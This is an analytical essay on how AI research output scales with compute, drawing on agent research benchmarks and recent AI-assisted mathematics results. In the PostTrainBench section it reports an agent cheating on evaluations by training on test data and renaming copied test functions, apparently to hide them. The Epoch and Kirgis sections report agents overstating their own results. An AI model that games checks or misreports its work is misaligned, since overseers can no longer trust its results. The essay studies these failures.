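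A broader formula in the same study predicts success from model capability, the number of agents, the number of tools and measures of coordination. It has 20 fitted constants but explains only 37 per cent of the variation in combinations left out of the fit, while a version with four constants explains 36 per cent. The larger formula is more useful for choosing between kinds of team, and correctly predicted the best kind in 87 per cent of the combinations it was tested on.

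These results suggest that adding agents will help AI scientists most with work that divides into parts that can be done in parallel. DeepScientist, for example, assigned each GPU a different weakness to fix, and its agents could work on these at the same time. Extra agents would probably help less with a series of experiments in which each depends on the last, as in the wall-crafting task.

### Where the result might carry over

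Deng and colleagues expect research to scale similarly in fields where feedback is informative, an agent can keep its work and gradually revise it, and there is an independent final test. They say improving computer code meets these conditions, and repeatable data analysis and scientific modelling may too. They expect different patterns where judges disagree about what counts as success, feedback is slow, or experiments are expensive.

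Kosmos doesn't meet these conditions because it has no reliable way to check during a run whether a finding is true. A-Lab gets clear but slow feedback, so its best balance between long and short searches would also depend on how many furnaces it has and how soon the result is needed.

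## Agents compared with human researchers on the same problems

Deng and colleagues' formula compares language models with one another, so it can't show what a person would have achieved in the same time. Measuring that requires people and agents to work on the same problems with the same budget. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an early comparison of this kind in 2024.

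### Equal hours in RE-Bench

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) compares human experts with AI agents on seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a GPU program run faster or repairing a damaged language model. The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The agents were built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which were among the strongest models of the time. On each task, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

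With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human researchers. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents did better early on because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as quickly as a person, but the humans gained more from extra time.

The time limit therefore determines whether humans or agents score higher, so the slope of each curve matters more than any single score. As the time budget grew 16-fold, from 2 to 32 hours, the ratio of human to agent scores rose eightfold, from 0.25 to 2. If both curves were power laws, the human exponent would exceed the agent exponent by log 8 / log 16, or 0.75.

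The slope also determines how long an agent would need to catch up. The best agent would have had to double its score to match the human researchers' 32-hour score. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling takes ten times as long, or about 320 hours. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as long, or nearly four years.

As Deng and colleagues point out, however, RE-Bench varies both the length and the number of attempts, and keeps the best one. The human score at 32 hours is therefore the best of four eight-hour attempts, often by four different people. Part of the human advantage may come from four experts having more varied ideas than four copies of a model. The human score at two hours was taken partway through longer attempts, and people might have worked differently if they had expected to stop then.

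The agents tested in RE-Bench are now two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a new metric for summarising an agent's ability on optimisation problems, including those in RE-Bench. METR also noted that AI's contributions to research are hard to compare with human effort, and that reports of them over-represent successes.

### Ten hours on one GPU

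Post-training is the stage that turns a model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents a small untuned model, a benchmark to improve on, one GPU and ten hours. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. Four models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. *TrainExplorer* (2026) later ran newer agents under the same rules, including the one based on Claude Opus 4.8:

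| Model or agent | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Untuned models shown a few examples | 18.1 | 24% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| Developers' own tuned versions | 51.1 | 100% |

Progress has been fast, but the first part of the gap is the easiest to close. Untuned models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 just by fixing this. They expected much further progress to require harder techniques, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model. Nearly all the agents used the standard method of training on example answers and spent their effort on the data and settings.

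Human developers spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training and want a model that is good at many tasks, while an agent had ten hours and a single target. The agents sometimes beat the developers when the target was narrow enough. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's models to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version.

Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. After one hour, agents scored about 10 to 12, a gain of 2.5 to 4.5 points over the untuned models. After ten hours, the gain was 9.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.2 for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Increasing the time tenfold therefore increased the gain roughly two to five times, which corresponds to a power-law exponent between 0.3 and 0.7. Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten.

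An attempt to extend the curve to 20 hours failed because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. Some typically finished within two or three hours even when they had ten. A curve plotted against the time allowed can therefore flatten because agents stop early, even if more work would improve their results.

Cheating can instead make the slope too steep. A language model checked each run for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions, and runs that used them received the untuned model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, then the best agent, also cheated most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions copied from the test, apparently to disguise them. If stronger agents are better at finding shortcuts, a benchmark that doesn't check for them will overstate how much research ability grows with model quality.

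### Ideas and execution in ResearchGym

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents problems that researchers had recently solved. They took five papers that had earned distinctions at 2025 conferences, kept the data, scoring code and older methods, and removed the new method. An agent based on GPT-5 then had 12 hours and $10 of model calls to beat the best older method. It made three attempts at each task.

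Only one of the 15 attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 32 per cent. In the successful attempt, the agent's method for explaining time-series predictions beat the older one by 31 per cent on one main measure but fell 8 per cent short on the other. The reported improvement of 11.5 per cent is the average of the two.

Performance usually levelled off after about nine hours, and the agent spent the remaining time on retries and debugging. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve.

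To see whether the agent lacked good ideas or the ability to carry them out, they told it the main idea of the missing method and let it try again. The table gives scores as a fraction of the human method's score:

| Task | Average of three attempts | Best of three | One attempt with the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
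| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 0.64 | 1.07 | no valid result |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a greater obstacle than ideas. In the reinforcement-learning task, for example, the agent understood that it should build a generator of artificial training data, but the generator never produced any. The conclusion is reasonable, because knowing the idea was not enough to beat the older methods. But a single attempt should be compared with the average attempt, not the best of three. If the invalid result counts as zero, the average across tasks was 0.53 with the idea and 0.39 without it, so the idea may have helped, although five attempts are too few to be sure.

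The agent's own ideas were also repetitive. In more than 20 attempts at the first task, it always combined the same two techniques under different names, so running many copies would have added little variety. It handled parallel experiments badly. In one run it started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

### A week of work against a human record

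Newer models can use much longer runs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that takes 3,290 steps, while the best human entry claims 2,600. They had eight GPUs, no internet access, and the knowledge that a better method existed. The table shows how much of the 690-step gap some of the leading agents closed. The exponents are calculated from the two results in each row:

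| Model | Gap closed after 1 day | Gap closed by the best result | Days | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 | 0.36 |

More time clearly helped here, for far longer than the nine hours after which GPT-5 levelled off in ResearchGym. It is easier to keep improving on this task because every change has a numerical score and small gains can be combined. The exponents are rough, since each comes from two points on one run. They also may not hold for a typical run, because Prime Intellect generally extended the run that was ahead after a day, and only if it looked promising.

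We also can't tell whether people would have progressed faster or slower than Claude Fable 5 over the same nine days, because the record builds on the work of many contributors and wasn't set in a timed attempt.

According to Prime Intellect, almost all the models found the same useful ideas, none of them fundamentally new. The models differed in how they experimented. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, and weaker agents often rejected an idea after a single run. If a change improves the result by one standard deviation of this random variation, comparing one run with the change and one without it would make the change look harmful about 24 per cent of the time. With three runs of each, that falls to 11 per cent.

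Stronger agents repeated experiments with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Claude Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Most of its advantage over weaker models therefore seems to come from careful testing and interpretation.

### Rediscovering a hidden method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent a method rather than improve a score step by step. It asked them to match a discovery that people had already made but the models had never seen: Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

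Epoch found that, even after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the agents' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The test is demanding, because most methods that researchers try don't work at all. It also covers only one problem, and a different hidden method might have reversed the order of the two models.

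The experiments did not produce a comparable invention, but a best effort at one level of spending doesn't show how the quality of inventions changes with spending. To measure that, Epoch would have to compare the best inventions from, say, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 of experiments, with several runs at each level.

The agents' reports overstated what they had achieved. This is a problem for any study that counts discoveries from an AI scientist's own papers, because an agent can still write a confident paper about an invention that achieves 2 per cent of the human gain. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined a larger sample of 135 follow-up papers written by agents. None met all the conditions for success, and 114 failed an integrity check.

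Epoch also tested two newer models that had already learned about the hidden method in training. They did better than the earlier models but didn't fully solve the task. Their results can't be compared with the earlier ones because they may draw on both recall and invention. The results do suggest, like those from the hints in ResearchGym, that having the right idea isn't enough.

This problem will recur with every new generation of models. Once a method is public, later models are likely to learn about it in training, so it can only test whether models trained earlier can invent it. Epoch could hide a newer discovery from each generation, but the discoveries would differ in difficulty. If one model achieved 15 per cent of the gain from one method and its successor achieved 30 per cent of the gain from another, the successor might be better or its problem might be easier. Researchers could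 reduce this uncertainty by testing old and new models on many of the same hidden methods before those methods become public.

### Research questions without a score

Testing agents on unpublished research avoids the problem that they may remember published answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a tabular model has changed. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate GPU budget. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing for a conference.

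The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents went wrong mainly after they had their first ideas. They tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, abandoned them when the results were poor, and moved on to less interesting claims. In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could work, although it had about 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The agents did not hide bad results, but they overstated their conclusions by treating a few failed tests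 as proof that something was impossible.

Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues gave both agents an extra 24 hours. One used part of it for a nine-hour experiment with a new method, which failed, and neither paper became acceptable. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about tables instead spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one properly.

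Claude Opus 4.8 produced poorer literature reviews and much worse writing in trial runs where it used less computation by not reasoning before answering. But these runs had the same basic failings as those with reasoning, so Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed the outcome.

The agents had another agent review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding qualifications instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Nam and colleagues used the same reviewer as their independent judge of ScientistTwo's papers, so its approval may be weak evidence that a paper is good.

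The agents' main weakness could be interpreted as either judgement or creativity, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about which it was. It was not engineering, which had been the greater obstacle for GPT-5 in ResearchGym. With newer models, the bottleneck may have shifted from running experiments to deciding which ones are worth running, but the tasks also differed, so the two studies can't establish this.

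The evidence is also limited to two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Blind reviewers might have been kinder, but both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected automatically. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, acknowledges that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI. They would like to include researchers who disagree with them in future studies.

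### Research tasks from a real workplace

Epoch has also tested agents on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, using the standards they apply to human colleagues. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent.

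In November, Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. If the tasks and grading were the same as in October, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. A study that takes several months to design, run and grade can therefore be out of date when it appears.

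The two models scored about the same on Epoch's index of general capability but differed by 17 points on research work. The gap might be smaller on other tasks, since the comparison used only 11, but if it holds, the index leaves out something important to research. That would be a problem for scaling laws that use such an index to measure capability. Deng and colleagues used a similar index in their formula, and Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch's own.

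In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Settling for a first attempt and favouring one's own work are weaknesses of judgement more than technical skill. An agent with the first weakness won't benefit much from a larger budget, and an agent with the second can't reliably choose the best of several attempts.

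Agents that can't finish a project alone may still speed up researchers who can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published in November. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Anthropic's researchers can choose the questions and judge the results themselves, so this finding is consistent with the tests of agents working alone.

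Anthropic has also tested agents on the problem of using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, where a program can grade the outcome. It considers automated research on such problems already practical, and thinks the main bottleneck is now designing measures that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws in the measures. Mathematicians can largely avoid this difficulty by having a computer check each proof.

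## Mathematics, where results can be checked cheaply

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes out a proof in full detail so that a computer can check it with almost no human labour. The strongest evidence that AI has raised research output also comes from mathematics.

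### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. The best earlier year had four, and 1992 to 2025 had fewer than 32 in total. The recent annualized pace is 16 times the old record and at least 70 times the old average, a jump too large for chance to explain.

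djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. This leaves little room for choosing problems that happen to suit AI, but it favours old questions with well-known names over equally deep ones that few papers mention. The cut-off date for the mentions matters too, because a newly solved problem attracts papers and would climb a ranking that included them.

Another list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), ranks problems by importance. Language models compared pairs of problems, and a statistical model combined the results into the ranking. The 6 October edition labels 243 of the 500 problems as open with special cases solved. Anyone counting resolved problems has to decide how to treat these partial solutions.

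djbinder also classed the results as proofs or counterexamples. A counterexample refutes a general claim with a single case, and one might expect computers to be especially good at finding those. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Of the 32 problems, AI systems solved some of the recent ones on their own, and people solved others with heavy AI assistance. The count is good evidence that mathematics with AI is moving much faster, but it doesn't show how much AI systems achieve alone.

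### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI published figures for the computation behind its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the problem, which carries a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. The proof relies on a smooth outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows.

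OpenAI claims that 10,000 of its AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems*, 2026). According to OpenAI figures quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents found the proof in about 88 hours, after sending 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 worked on this problem, each produced about 13 million tokens on average. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it, about a fifth as long as the search took.

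OpenAI tried several other famous problems at the same time and used about 300 billion tokens in all. Willison calculates that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, although the internal model may have cost more or less to run. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million. The larger figure is the better guide for a laboratory planning a similar project, because nobody knew beforehand which problem would be solved.

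One run gives only one point on a scaling curve. If 1,000 agents would have found the same proof in 88 hours, the other 9,000 added nothing, but if 1,000 would have needed 880 hours, speed grew in proportion to the number of agents. Only smaller runs on the same problem, using a model that hadn't already learned the proof, could distinguish these cases.

OpenAI also had information that the token count doesn't reflect. It started the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. A laboratory can use such a rumour to decide where to direct its compute, and Willison suggests that one could now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of searching.

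OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for almost a year with extensive help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release. It thought it unlikely that de-identified usage data had helped improve its models, but couldn't rule it out. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If earlier human work did contribute, the figure of 130 billion tokens understates what the proof required.

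### The Riemann hypothesis and its 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis states that they lie on its centre line. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude.

In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore drew on an expert's judgement about which approach to pursue, as well as on compute. A laboratory can buy ten times as many GPUs more easily than it can find ten mathematicians with that judgement, so a curve plotting research output against compute alone would be a poor guide to repeating the achievement.

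The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read nonstop at one line per second. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the release. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both versions.

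Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that it means what mathematicians intend. This is easy when the statement is short. In October, OpenAI had published a weaker theorem, that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Lean's standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error.

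The October theorem also shows why discoveries are hard to count. It was a major advance when it appeared, but the full hypothesis implies it. Together they would count as two theorems but only one resolved problem.

### What a success rate leaves out

The weaker theorem was part of a much larger release on 6 October, when OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. The release is unusually informative because OpenAI also disclosed that its model had tried about 4,000 research problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

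Even with the number of attempts known, the success rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues give the percentages behind these figures:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent. The model is unlikely to have become so much worse, so the problems were probably harder the second time. A success rate is a poor measure of a system unless the mix of problems stays the same.

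According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this is 1 to 20 million tokens and would cost $100 to $1,000. But each of the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents produced a similar number of tokens.

The three hours cover only the attempts that succeeded. If the unsuccessful ones also took three hours each, the project used 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours per published result. The cost of OpenAI's August results is also unclear. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's statement that the tokens needed to solve the ten problems would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read the figure as a limit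 for each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. The cost per solution could therefore be about $200 or up to $2,000, before counting any failures.

### Why the rise is not yet a scaling law

Disclosed costs range from about $200 for an August result to millions of dollars for Navier–Stokes. Although that range is wide enough for a scaling law, Navier–Stokes was a much harder problem, so comparing it with the August results shows how difficulty affects cost, not how much more a laboratory would discover with a larger budget. Developers haven't disclosed the compute used for most of the 32 problems in djbinder's count.

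The models changed as well. OpenAI's August results came from an early version of Astra, and its September and October results came from a newer internal model. Anthropic used internal Claude models for the Riemann hypothesis. A laboratory that spent the same amount every month would still have solved more problems in October than in June.

People also steered the models towards problems they thought worth solving. In Anderson's *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), a mathematician describes how easy this has become. Someone finds a published open problem, ideally a conjecture by a respected mathematician, and gives a model the link with some encouragement. The model may produce a proof an hour or two later. If thousands more people do this, the number of solved problems will rise even if the models and the compute used per attempt stay the same.

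Counts of solved problems can also be misleading. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier. A system that is good at searching the literature could raise the count without proving anything. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving listed problems a crude metric. It judges that mathematics has probably sped up, and notes that paper submissions have doubled in some areas in under a year.

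A fixed list also runs out. If AI systems resolve 32 per cent of the remaining problems every six months, a list of 100 yields 32 in the first half-year, 22 in the second and 15 in the third. Output would halve within a year even if the systems became no less capable. If the remaining problems are harder than the resolved ones, output would fall faster.

Mathematicians can always pose more problems, but Tao (2026) argues that good ones are scarce and that AI is now using them up without replacing them. He compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. For instance, finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi is an open problem, but the answer would teach mathematicians almost nothing. A laboratory could keep increasing its count of solved problems by moving to ones like this, but the count would then be meaningless.

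Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Each model gets four attempts at each of a set of open problems, with the same tools and a limit of one million output tokens per attempt. This makes successive models easier to compare, but the test doesn't show the effect of compute, because the limit is fixed. A model can also easily fail all four attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If its chance of success on each attempt is 10 per cent, this will happen about two-thirds of the time.

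### Many attempts at the same problem

In the simplest case, a scaling law for mathematics might describe repeated sampling, in which a model attempts the same problem many times and a checker looks for a correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On a set of real software bugs, coverage rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. On several tasks, a formula based on a power law in the number of attempts fitted the results well.

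The power law is surprising because the chance of continued failure on any single problem falls much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The problems in a set differ greatly in difficulty. After k attempts, the model has probably solved those with p well above 1/k, and the unsolved ones are mostly those with p below it. If the number of problems with very small p follows a power law, so does the share left unsolved:

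unsolved share ∝ k^(−b)

With b = 0.5, four times as many attempts halve the unsolved share. If 40 per cent of the problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts, 20 per cent remain after 400 and 10 per cent after 1,600. The exponent b depends on the set of problems as much as on the model, so a laboratory that measured it on exercises couldn't assume the same value for famous conjectures.

Brown and colleagues found that methods for choosing an answer without an automatic checker, such as taking the most common one, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Lean removes this limit for mathematical proofs that the model can write in Lean. In most sciences, checking a result would require a slow physical experiment.

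### What the next discovery costs

Repeated sampling assumes that somebody has already chosen the problem. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard considered a system that generates its own candidates, keeps the good ones and learns from them. Their model of this process, described in *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), has four steps:

1. An AI model generates a batch of candidates, such as theorems with proofs.
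2. A verifier accepts or rejects each one.
3. The accepted candidates join a permanent collection.
4. The collection is used to retrain the model, which changes what it generates next.

Avestimehr and colleagues then asked how many attempts it takes to find D different valid results. The answer depends on how likely an attempt is to find each one. They assumed a Zipf tail, in which the jth most likely result has a probability of about c·j^(−α) per attempt, with α above 1. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, with a few very common words and many rare ones.

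After S attempts, the system has generated the jth result about S·c·j^(−α) times on average. This equals 1 at rank

J = (c·S)^(1/α)

The system has probably found most of the results ranked above J. Each result ranked below J is unlikely to have turned up, but there are many of them. Adding up their expected appearances gives about J/(α − 1), which is also proportional to J. The total number of discoveries, D, therefore grows as S^(1/α). Turning this around gives the number of attempts needed:

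S ∝ D^α

If every attempt costs the same, the total cost also grows as D^α. With α = 1.5, twice as many discoveries cost 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much. Ten times the compute yields 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6, times as many discoveries. The result depends strongly on α:

| α | Cost of twice as many discoveries | Discoveries with 10 times the compute | Discoveries with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
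| 1.1 | 2.1 times | 8.1 times | 530 times |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.2 times | 10 times |

The returns diminish because the system keeps producing results it already has. Jones's exponent λ allows for similar duplicated effort among researchers, but NOVA derives the diminishing returns from how likely the system is to produce each result. A larger α concentrates the probability on fewer results, so the first discoveries come quickly and the later ones take very many attempts.

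The average cost per discovery can mislead a laboratory deciding whether to continue. If the total cost is proportional to D^1.5, where D is the number of discoveries, the next discovery costs 1.5 times the average so far. A laboratory that has spent an average of $1,000 per discovery should expect to pay $1,500 for the next one.

### When false results outnumber true ones

The cost formula counts only valid results. A real verifier also accepts some invalid ones, and their share grows as the system progresses. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

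For example, suppose that 0.1 per cent of attempts are new and valid, 90 per cent are invalid, and the rest repeat known results. The verifier accepts every valid result and rejects 99.9 per cent of invalid ones. In a million attempts, it accepts 1,000 valid new results and 900 invalid ones, so about 47 per cent of the accepted results, excluding repeats, are false.

As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid results become rarer. The table keeps the verifier and the share of invalid attempts the same:

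| New, valid attempts | True results per million attempts | False results per million attempts | Share of accepted results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 900 | 90% |

To keep the false share at 5 per cent in the middle row, the verifier could accept only about one invalid attempt in 17,000. In the bottom row, it would have to be ten times stricter than that. A verifier that was good enough at the start can therefore become useless later, even if it hasn't changed. Counting accepted results would also understate the slowdown. From the top row to the bottom, accepted results per million attempts fall about 11-fold, from 10,900 to 1,000, while true results fall 100-fold.

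When a verifier also rejects valid results, a larger share of the results it accepts are false. If the verifier in the middle row also rejected half of the valid results, it would accept 500 true results and 900 false ones, so 64 per cent of the accepted results would be false.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave an internal model ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company considered at least five of the ten proofs likely to be correct, but experts found an error in another that the company had been confident about. If those six were all the proofs it was confident about, one in six was wrong.

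The October release did better. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Four days is a short time to examine 722 papers, so three is a minimum. An error in one paper can also affect others that rely on it. OpenAI's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote.

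Lean is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof, but it can accept a valid proof of a mistranslated problem. Suppose 1 per cent of 4,000 formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove. A model that proves all 40 of these and 9 per cent of the others would have 396 checked proofs, 10 per cent of them for the wrong statement. The share of bad results is ten times the share of bad statements because the faulty statements are so much easier to prove. At the time of Leech and colleagues' review, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

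### Lock-in and how to prevent it

Retraining on accepted results can also narrow the search. In NOVA, it makes the model more likely to generate results like those already accepted. If nothing counteracts this bias, it grows every round, and other valid results may become so unlikely that the system never finds them. Avestimehr and colleagues call this lock-in.

If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of generating a particular proof on each attempt and makes 100 attempts per round, it would probably find the proof within ten rounds without retraining, and almost certainly within 50. But if each round of retraining halves the chance, the expected number of times the proof appears is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of ever finding it is only about 18 per cent.

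The remedy in NOVA is anchoring, which means pulling the model back at each update towards a fixed base distribution, such as the output of the original pretrained model. Developers might do this by mixing original data into the retraining. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that anchoring keeps every result's probability within a constant factor of its base probability. If that factor is 10, the probability of finding the proof in the example never falls below 1 in 10,000 per attempt. The system then has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding it in each round, or about 95 per cent over 300 rounds.

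With anchoring, the system will eventually find every valid result in a finite domain if the base model can generate each of them, the system never loses a discovery, and the verifier accepts valid results often enough and never accepts invalid ones. This may require far more than any practical budget allows. Anchoring can't help find a proof that the base model would never produce, and it doesn't remove false results already in the collection.

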